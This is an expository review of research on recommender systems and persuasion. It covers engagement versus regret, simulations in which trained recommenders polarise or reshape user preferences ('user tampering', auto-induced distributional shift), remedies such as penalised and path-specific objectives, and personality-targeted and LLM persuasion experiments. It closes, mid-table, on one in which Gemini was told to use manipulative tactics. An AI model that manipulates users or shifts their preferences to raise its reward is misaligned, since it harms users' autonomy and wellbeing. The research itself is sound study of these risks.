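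Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Engagement may therefore be a fair guide to what some users want, but a company that looks only at totals can't tell which users they are.

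Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Maya foresees the downside of an app that is too hard to stop using, so she stays away. A person who underestimates that downside will keep opening the app, so a company may be able to make it harder to stop using than the model predicts before that person leaves.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms, and included only adults who answered a Facebook advertisement. The researchers also helped people set their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that help. The benefits of cutting down were modest. The payments raised an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and did not significantly change happiness or anxiety.

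People can also use something too much and still get a great deal from it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. They suggest separating addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether people would choose in advance to have the feature. If someone would switch off autoplay at breakfast but watches whatever it plays at midnight, her choice at breakfast shows what she values more clearly than her watch time does.

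### Time spent and regret

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of a social media session is only weakly related to how much people regret it, so a company that simply aimed for shorter sessions might not reduce regret much. For a week, 21 people, mostly students, rated their regret from 1 to 7 soon after using social media, for a total of 1,445 sessions. Regret had a correlation of only 0.20 with session length, but 0.48 with how far people felt they had exceeded the time they meant to spend. Putting both into one statistical model halved the effect of length but barely changed the effect of overshooting.

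Only about a fifth of the variation in regret was between people. The rest was between sessions by the same person, and regret was higher at night. Regret behaves more like a state than a trait, so even an accurate personality score would predict it poorly.

People reported their intentions after the session, when they already knew how they felt about it. Someone who regrets spending an hour may wrongly remember planning to spend ten minutes, which could inflate the stronger correlation. Overshooting is also an awkward measure for new experiences. If Maya opens the app for five minutes, discovers lake swimming and stays for forty, she has overshot her intention but may be delighted.

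### The case for engagement

People tend to leave services that waste their time, and companies have learned this from their own experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which Facebook removed some of the rules that pushed down clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. These users were more active than everyone else after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube began to rank "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was rising. A company that measures engagement over years therefore has some commercial reason to give people what they value. Return visits are better evidence of what people value than clicks are, though people also return out of habit, as smokers do to cigarettes.

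Platforms also measure satisfaction. Five of the seven at the workshop already surveyed users about individual items. They generally train a model on the few answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li and colleagues found that viewing and interaction were higher than usual for videos that satisfied people and lower for videos that didn't. They then trained the ranking model on the answers as well as on behaviour, and compared it with the existing model for seven days in two parts of the platform. Watch time rose by 0.56% in one and 0.46% in the other, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell.

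So satisfaction and engagement can improve together, at least over a week and from one video to the next. But the satisfaction question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or got halfway through a video, and it covers only that video. It would miss any regret Maya felt about spending an evening on sixty videos, even if she was satisfied with each one.

Surveys also have errors. People at the workshop said that answers change with the wording, so that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" produce different results. On five-point scales, almost everyone answers 4 or 5. One platform's predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at about 0.2, which is lower than the usual correlation for personality traits inferred from Facebook data. The method of asking matters too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people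 interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed by 48% to 29%. Among those who set their preferences through a structured manual process, the split was 33% to 28%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The things people say they want may not be good for them or for anyone else. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by people's stated preferences, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so asking people what they want doesn't remove their biases. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might do better.

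### Fifteen other reasons to recommend something

Suppose a company solved all these problems and knew exactly what each user valued. It might still recommend something else. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare platforms' recommendations with a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no other interest in the outcome would suggest. They list fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from it, and engagement is only one of them:

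| When or why it pays | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Value now | earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; getting users to pay more; paid recommendations; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
| Value later | engagement and return visits; shaping how users see the options; steering demand to suit the platform's operations; making users depend on its other services; protecting its position as a gateway |
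| Influence, welfare and integrity | persuading users on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; keeping the platform safe and honest |

The pottery studio paid to be recommended to Owen on a lonely evening. An app that suggests a lake swim to Maya mainly to see how she reacts is learning her preferences, which may benefit her later. A platform may also hold back content to protect people, as when it stops showing diet videos to a 16-year-old who would have watched them.

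Franck and Peitz point out that users often can't tell whether an item ranks high because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform is favouring its own product. Better measures of satisfaction would help a company that was trying to serve its users but misjudging what they wanted, but they wouldn't stop a company from putting the paid class above the free running club when it knew Maya would prefer the club.

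## Can a recommender gain by changing what people want?

People's tastes change, partly because of what they see, but a company that measures engagement or satisfaction usually treats those tastes as fixed and tries to serve them better. If some tastes produce more clicks than others, a recommender can raise its score by predicting Maya's tastes more accurately or by shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

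### Two items over ten rounds

Suppose the app has only two items to recommend. Maya clicks on item A with probability 0.5 whenever she sees it. She clicks on item B with probability 0.3 the first time, and each showing raises that by 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9. If the app shows the same item in every round, the expected clicks are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
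| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

Showing A every time and showing B every time both yield 2.5 clicks after five rounds, but after ten B is well ahead. A myopic system shows A because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and it keeps showing A because B becomes more attractive only when Maya sees it. A system with long-horizon training maximises total clicks over all ten rounds, so it shows B every time. It gets 0.3 fewer clicks than it would by showing A in the first two rounds, and 2.2 more from the fourth round onwards.

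Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the value of a click relative to one a round earlier. A factor of 0 makes the system myopic. If Maya keeps using the app indefinitely, B becomes the better choice once the factor passes about 0.69, which corresponds to a fairly short horizon.

B could be jazz, which many people enjoy only after hearing a fair amount of it, or an online slot machine, or clips that make Maya a little angrier at motorists each time. The clicks would be the same in each case, so they can't be used to distinguish education from manipulation. A system that plans far enough ahead to introduce her to an acquired taste can also build a habit she would be better off without.

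People who worry about this often treat three separate claims as one: that recommendations change what people want, that training rewards a system for changing it, and that the change leaves people worse off. Any of these can be true without the others. In the jazz example, training rewards the system for changing Maya's taste, but the change is good for her. If B started at 0.6, even a myopic system would show it every time and push it up to 0.9. Her taste would change just as much, but the system would choose B only to get the next click and, by its own measure, would gain nothing from the change.

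### How training can find the shortcut

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. But a news recommender that makes its readers more predictable has made its task easier without getting better at it.

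Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the system's score, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist. In the two-item example, an incentive to show B is present, but myopic training hides it by never crediting a recommendation with later clicks. They found that engineers can expose a hidden incentive by accident, without changing the training goal.

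They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on the current round, but many populations ended up cooperating. A learner that had recently cooperated was receiving the extra point when the learners were compared, so the procedure copied it.

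Another common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Even when it gave future rewards no weight, it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so cooperating tended to coincide with good rewards that the previous move had produced.

A company that compares versions of its recommender over several weeks and keeps the one with the highest engagement could end up favouring a version because of how it changed users, even if the model itself optimises only for short-term results. This is an extrapolation from the game, and the experiments did not test it.

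Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Their simulated readers grew more interested in any topic the system showed them, and came back more often if they liked it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests moved faster and further. This extra movement appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system may have to be fairly accurate before it can gain by changing what readers want. The researchers built the shift in interests into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how easily real readers change, but it does show that the choice of training method can make a shift larger.

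### A recommender that polarises its users

Long-horizon systems usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones lead to the highest total reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulated recommender of political articles trained this way. It recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, an effect taken from studies of social media and greatly simplified.

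The trained system used roughly the first quarter of a session to identify which side a user was on. For the next quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed articles from the user's own side, and these got more clicks than they would have at the start. It recommended centrist articles to centrists, whom it could not polarise.

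Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. This is the comparison suggested earlier for Priya's diet videos, and a programmer can simulate both worlds.

The tampering gained the recommender little. A crude rule that recommended articles at random for the first ten, then stuck to whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Training still produced the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated it. A company in this position could stop the tampering and lose almost no engagement, but because its engagement figures would be much the same either way, it would have to look for the tampering to find it.

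### Estimating a shift before release

Both simulations depend on rules that researchers wrote about how users change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning such rules from a platform's logs instead, so that engineers can estimate how a new recommender would affect people before releasing it.

As in X's search for posts, the method multiplies two lists of numbers, one for Maya's current preferences and one for an item, to get the item's value to her. It assumes that the higher an item's value, the more likely she is to pick it from those on the screen. A neural network estimates her current preferences from the sets of items she has seen and the choices she made. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with this choice rule, reproduce the choices recorded in the logs.

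To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software simulates how Maya would respond to it. The recommender produces a list, and the software draws a choice for her, adds the list and the choice to her history, and estimates her preferences again. It then repeats the process. After many runs, engineers can see where people's preferences would probably end up.

They can also train a recommender to avoid large shifts. At each step it then maximises

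score = value under her current preferences + ν₁ × value under her initial preferences + ν₂ × value under the preferences she would have had with a random recommender

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the developer sets. Ordinary training counts only the value under current preferences. If a system turns Maya into a devoted fan of something she used to dislike, that value is high, but the two added terms pull the score down.

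Nobody can observe real preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users all started near 130 degrees. Around 80 and 270 degrees their choices became less random, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. They also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. With equal weights on all three terms, and with access to the true rules by which the users changed, the average totals were:

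| System | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, ordinary training | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, ordinary training | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

With ordinary training, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but from items that had slightly negative value by users' original preferences. The penalty removed most of the shift in preferences. It also cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. The paper describes this drop as slight, but it would not be slight for a company that reports a 0.04% gain in watch time.

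The method still ranked the penalised system above the ordinary one when the researchers had to learn the rules from 7,500 simulated sessions. But the learned model underestimated the problem in the ordinary system, which is the one engineers would want it to flag. For the penalised long-horizon system trained on the learned model, the three values added up to 15.52, and the model estimated 15.15. For the ordinary one, they added up to 3.36, and the model estimated 7.17.

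Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would gain by shifting people's preferences, and they note that this may not be true of all real settings.

### A change compared with what?

A penalty on change needs a baseline, meaning an account of what the person would have wanted otherwise. In the two-item example, the choice of baseline determines which item the system shows. Suppose an item's value is its chance of a click, and the score includes a single baseline term with a weight of 1. If the baseline is Maya's initial preferences, ten showings of B are worth 10 × 0.3 = 3.0. B scores 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9 and A scores 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0, so the system shows A. If the baseline is a random recommender, Maya would have seen B about half the time and come to like it somewhat anyway. Ten showings of B are then worth about 5.2, so B scores 12.1 to A's 10.0 and the system shows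 B.

Each baseline treats some changes as acceptable. If the standard is what Maya wanted at the start, every taste she acquires counts against the system, even one she went looking for. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to a related proposal to reward a system according to a stored model of the user's old preferences, because someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would still see very little of it.

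Carroll and colleagues call the changes that happen under a random recommender "natural". They use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for a person looking through everything on offer and deciding for herself. But a random selection reflects whatever the platform stocks. If half the uploads were gambling streams, a growing interest in gambling would count as natural. And without the app, Maya would be talking to friends, reading or out running, not watching random videos.

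Instead of a single penalty, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping the total distance a system may move someone's preferences from the baseline over a given period, as well as the size of any one step. According to the paper, the appropriate baseline depends partly on culture and stage of development. For example, a complete change of musical taste within a year is ordinary at 14 but would be more surprising at 50.

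More data would improve the forecast of how Maya's preferences would change under each recommender, but someone would still have to choose which of those futures to compare her with and how large the budget should be. Those choices determine how much a company may change a person and which changes count as growing up.

### Taking away the reward

Another approach lets preferences change but ensures that the system gains nothing by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes preferences as "delicate" because it is hard to specify what they should be and easy for a system to damage them if it has a motive to.

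A video may lead Maya to click more later because she enjoyed it and came back for more, or because it changed her tastes. A path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that do not come through changes in her tastes. The software calculates this by scoring each recommendation as if her tastes had developed in some default way, such as staying the same. With her tastes held at their starting point, ten showings of B score 3.0 and ten of A score 5.0, so even a system that looks ten rounds ahead shows A.

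Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream before it melts and 1 point for arriving late. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short path. A learner with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person happens to fall in. In the same way, if a friend takes Maya to a concert and she comes home a jazz fan, the app can start recommending jazz, but it has no incentive to make her a fan. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish removing an incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them the same, since good arguments and new evidence should be able to change people's minds.

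The remedy also limits discovery. If Maya would enjoy lake-swimming videos straight away and the app doesn't know it, the objective still rewards exploration, because the gain comes from knowing her better. But if she would need to hear ten jazz records before she enjoyed one, the gain would come from changing her taste, and the objective leaves it out. It excludes such gains whether the app has patiently taught her to enjoy music or hooked her like a slot machine.

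It is also hard to apply, because over more than one step, no experiment can measure these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Engineers therefore need a simulation they trust, and they have to observe the user's preferences at least partly.

Myopic training is simpler and removes much the same reward, as long as nothing around the system restores it. Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the reward from returning by rotating learners among different groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made to its own users. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news simulation. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, rotation slowed the drift in readers' interests at first but increased it later, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

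Neither remedy prevents shifts that the system has no incentive to cause. In the same simulation, path-specific training slowed the drift with no real loss of accuracy, but readers' interests kept changing because the simulated readers grew fonder of anything they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate one changes people's interests faster because it keeps showing them the same few topics. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a worse possibility, that the content that most interests people with a certain outlook might also radicalise them. A system optimised only for the next click would then radicalise them as a side effect.

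Large companies use long-horizon methods, and Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta. But the published gains are small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that live tests of one such method on YouTube, which covered components of the recommender rather than a full replacement, changed watch time by less than 1%. A small gain in watch time does not prove that the effect on users is small, because in the political simulation two strategies with similar clicks treated users very differently.

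### Ratings in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether real people change as the simulated ones do. The earliest careful ones tested the effect of the predicted rating that a recommender displays beside an item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments and concludes that the predicted rating acts as an anchor, a number towards which people shift their own judgments. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues give the details in an earlier version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

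In one experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that a recommender had predicted they would rate it 1.5, and told others that it had predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 2.78 in the low group, 3.48 in the high group and 3.22 among people who saw no prediction. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

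Another 197 people saw predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers had raised by 1.5 points for some people and lowered by 1.5 points for others. The two groups' ratings, relative to the true predictions, differed by 0.52 points. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each one-point change in the prediction moved their ratings by about 0.35 points on average.

These results concern what people reported, which may differ from what they enjoyed. In the sitcom experiment, the prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterwards cannot have changed the experience of watching, so it more likely served as a hint when people were deciding what to report. None of the experiments tested whether people later chose different programmes.

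Still, this is a real case in which a recommender does better by influencing people. If a prediction is one point too high, and displaying it raises the person's rating by 0.35 points, the measured error falls to 0.65 points. The system looks more accurate than it is, and it then learns from the ratings it has distorted.

### Attitudes on real feeds

Recent experiments with larger samples mostly measure political attitudes rather than personality traits or interests in the recommender's sense. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the YouTube interface and gave some people more partisan recommendations than others. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they found little effect on attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a single session can convert people.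 Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments could not detect a change that builds up over months.

Longer exposure on a real platform did change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41% of those who switched viewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed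 on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. This asymmetry on X suggests that the algorithm had already influenced them and that the effect lasted after it was switched off, partly through the accounts they had begun to follow. That could also explain why the 2020 test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes, a result some readers took as evidence that feeds do not influence opinion. In the two-item example, too, Maya would not go back to 0.3 just because the app stopped showing her B.

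Researchers can produce a larger effect on hostility when they deliberately try to change it. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes a ten-day experiment with just over 1,200 people, in which a browser extension reordered their real feeds to show more or less content expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party. Participants' feelings shifted by as much as they had previously shifted over at least three years. That could be a small shift if such feelings normally change slowly, but Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it took only days and small changes in exposure.

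These experiments show that feeds can change attitudes, but they are much weaker evidence that training rewards a recommender for doing so. X's algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions, but both could result from the kind of posts it promotes, even if the change in opinion produced no extra clicks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on people's real Facebook, X and Reddit feeds, and report that polarisation can be reduced without reducing engagement. If so, a platform does not need polarised users to keep people engaged, although a system trained on engagement might still polarise some. About 17,000 people installed the researchers' extension and only 9,386 kept it for a week or more, so the results come from people who were willing to keep using it.

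Whether the shift on X did harm depends on one's politics, and the researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing. Harm is easier to see in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, which reports a field experiment on a short-video platform. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to get some sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% that week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the promotion ended.

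The researchers believe that the recommender learned from the campaign which users already liked celebrity videos. But the campaign could also have given users a new taste for those videos, or a habit of staying up. In either case, the logs would show people watching more of something after seeing more of it. To distinguish between these explanations, the platform could have stopped the recommender from learning from some of the users who saw the campaign. If those users had still watched more celebrity videos than similar users who never saw it, when both groups were offered the same videos, that would have shown that the campaign changed the users and not just the system's model of them.

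## Does knowing someone's personality make them easier to influence?

An app that has identified Owen as shy could use that to select what to suggest, how to describe it and when to suggest it. It could show him a pottery class instead of a salsa night, mention the small group but leave out the end-of-term party, or suggest the class on an evening when he seems lonely.

Most experiments on personality and persuasion keep the product or political opinion the same for everyone and adapt only the wording to the person. A recommender mainly chooses items, and if it finds one that suits a user, it may not have to persuade them at all. The experiments therefore apply most directly to advertisements, notifications and suggestions written by an LLM, and only loosely to the order of videos in a feed.

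### Advertisements for introverts and extraverts

For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three real advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by their personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find which Likes went with high or low scores on a trait. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

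In one campaign, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week. They wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The advertisements reached 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Advertisements that matched the audience led to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 9.8 for those that didn't, so a match made people 1.54 times as likely to buy.

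A campaign for a crossword app matched advertisements to people's openness. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app when the advertisement matched their openness, but the effect came mainly from people low in openness. The last campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average. An advertisement asking whether they'd had a hard day led 0.37% of them to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual advertisement, which promised intense action.

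Matz and colleagues judged each person's personality from a single Like, and they expect a fuller profile to work better. But they used the Likes with the most extreme average scores, so their audiences may have differed more in personality than ordinary users do. The beauty and crossword campaigns had no neutral advertisement for comparison, so part of the gap between matched and mismatched advertisements may come from the wrong message putting people off rather than the right one persuading them.

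### Who saw which advertisement?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more basic objection, that Facebook doesn't show advertisements to people at random. Its software tries to show each one to the users most likely to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that if the advertisements in an experiment go to different mixes of users, a difference in results may be due to the users rather than the advertisements.

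Suppose, with invented numbers, that keen shoppers make 30 purchases per 100,000 people and everyone else makes 5, whichever advertisement they see. If keen shoppers are 40% of the people who see one advertisement and 20% of those who see another, the first will appear to produce 15 purchases per 100,000 and the second 10. Differences in who sees each advertisement can therefore produce nearly the gap in the beauty campaign without any persuasion.

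*Reply to Eckles et al* accepts that such software can threaten field studies in general, but argues that it is unlikely to explain the original results. The beauty campaign's design gives this argument some support. Each kind of advertisement sold more to the audience it was written for, whereas if one kind had simply reached keener shoppers, it would have sold more to both audiences. Facebook's software could still have produced this pattern by finding keener shoppers for the matching advertisement in each audience, because it can learn separately who responds to each advertisement.

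The click data are consistent with both explanations. The same share of people, 0.33%, clicked on matching and mismatching advertisements, so the difference in purchases seems to have arisen after the click. There were about 4.6 purchases for every 100 clicks on matching advertisements and 3.0 for every 100 on mismatching ones. The matching advertisements may have attracted people who were more serious about buying, or Facebook may have shown them to such people.

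The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes newer research that demonstrated this uneven delivery in a real A/B test. The researchers warn that platforms' comparisons of several advertisements don't support the same conclusions about cause and effect as a true randomised experiment. But they tell advertisers to keep using the tools to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings, which is all the beauty retailer needs to know. To find out whether matching a message to someone's personality makes it more persuasive, researchers would need to show each version to the same mix of people.

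### Messages written by language models

Online experiments can avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees what. LLMs have also made it easy to write a different message for every kind of person.

The most favourable results come from a 2024 paper by Matz and colleagues. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, summarise it as four studies in which ChatGPT's messages worked better when matched to the reader's psychological profile than when not personalised. According to Shen and colleagues, the profiles came from surveys, so they were based on people's own answers rather than guesses from their clicks.

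Meguellati and colleagues report that in a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two-thirds of debates when it had demographic details about the other person. However, demographic details are not personality traits, and a comparison with human debaters does not separate the benefit of those details from GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested a trait directly. They took ten real political advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to score how well each one's text would appeal to people high in openness. They then asked 440 people, and later about 800 more, to rate how persuasive the advertisements were and to complete an openness questionnaire. For each person and advertisement they calculated

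mismatch = |person's openness − advertisement's openness score|

with both measured in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the persuasiveness rating by 0.07 in the first group and 0.08 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers next had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements to suit people high or low in openness. The effect fell to 0.01 for GPT-3, which was not statistically significant, and to 0.03 for ChatGPT. The original ten advertisements probably differed in subject as well as wording, so matching people to them partly meant choosing the right item. Rewriting changed only the description, so knowing someone's openness may help more with choosing what to show them than with choosing the words. The effect may also have fallen because the rewritten advertisements were less distinctive.

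### When personalising adds little

Other experiments suggest that personalisation adds little to a good general message. Akbulut and colleagues describe large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) on political conversations with LLMs. Personalisation had only small effects. The number of facts in the LLM's answers mattered most, more than the size of the model. Meguellati and colleagues report that an earlier study using GPT-3 likewise found that personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-written general one.

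In Meguellati and colleagues' first study, 400 people compared advertisements written by an LLM with advertisements written by human experts, both tailored to openness or neuroticism. People preferred the LLM's version 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a draw. In the second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do. People preferred the LLM's version 59.1% of the time.

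These percentages show how well an LLM writes compared with a human. They don't show that general principles work better than matching someone's personality, because nobody compared the two kinds of advertisement with each other. The second study also used images, and the researchers attribute part of the LLM's advantage to how well its pictures and text fitted together. The results suggest that an LLM can outperform a human writer without knowing anything about the reader's traits.

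Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured donations of real money. Participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older religious conservative man might see an appeal written for a young left-wing woman with no religion.

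In the first study, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more than general ones, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalised appeals each received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general appeals and 11.0% for wrongly personalised ones. Personalising raised about a quarter of a cent more per appeal.

Both studies used the same LLM appeals, but the second used new human ones, and people wrote the personalised ones for readers like themselves. That might explain why personalisation worked the second time, but its benefit did not differ significantly between human and LLM appeals, so the second result could also be chance.

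### What could reconcile the results

The experiments seem to contradict one another partly because they compared different things:

| Experiment | Message matched to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty advertisements | Extraversion, judged from one Like | A mismatched advertisement | 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people against 9.8 |
| Political advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT | Openness, from a questionnaire | A less well matched advertisement | Ratings lower by 0.03 per standard deviation of mismatch |
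| Donation appeals, first study | Age, sex, politics and religiosity | A general appeal | No significant difference |
| Donation appeals, second study | The same | A general appeal | 13.7% of the bonus against 11.1% |
| Advertisements by LLMs and experts | Openness or neuroticism | A human advertisement for the same trait | 51.1% of choices against 48.9% |

A message mismatched to someone's personality is less persuasive than a good general one, so the same personalised message can look powerful when compared with the mismatched message and nearly useless when compared with the general one.

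The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, people rated the LLM's personalised and general appeals as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), although personalised appeals as a whole raised more money. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference. Ratings can also overstate an effect, since people can find an advertisement persuasive without acting on it.

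The quality of the profile may matter most for recommenders, because a wrong guess can do worse than no guess. If a matching message brought one more sale per 1,000 people than a general message, and a mismatching one brought one fewer, a company that knew everyone's traits would gain one sale per 1,000. A company that inferred traits from online behaviour and put 60% of people in the correct half would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 sales per 1,000, a fifth as many. If a mismatch lost more than one and a half times as many sales as a match gained, the company would do better to send everyone the general message.

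The evidence suggests that matching messages to their audience does make them more persuasive, but usually only slightly. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching had a correlation of 0.17 with persuasion, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in how people respond. The review covered many kinds of matching, and there is still little evidence on personalised LLM messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of LLMs with human persuaders and found almost no average difference, but only one of the 12 involved personalisation.

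### How much can a chatbot do without a profile?

A company might not need to know Owen's personality to influence him. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind effectively tested this, because they gave the LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, no profile of the people it talked to. Their nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

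Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They might rate a policy, divide imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two invented health supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. For half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, they didn't mention tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

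Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could put some of their bonus behind their final choice, for example by investing it or giving it to a campaign group. The table shows the share who did so, and the share who changed sides among those who had started on the opposite side:

| | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
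| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
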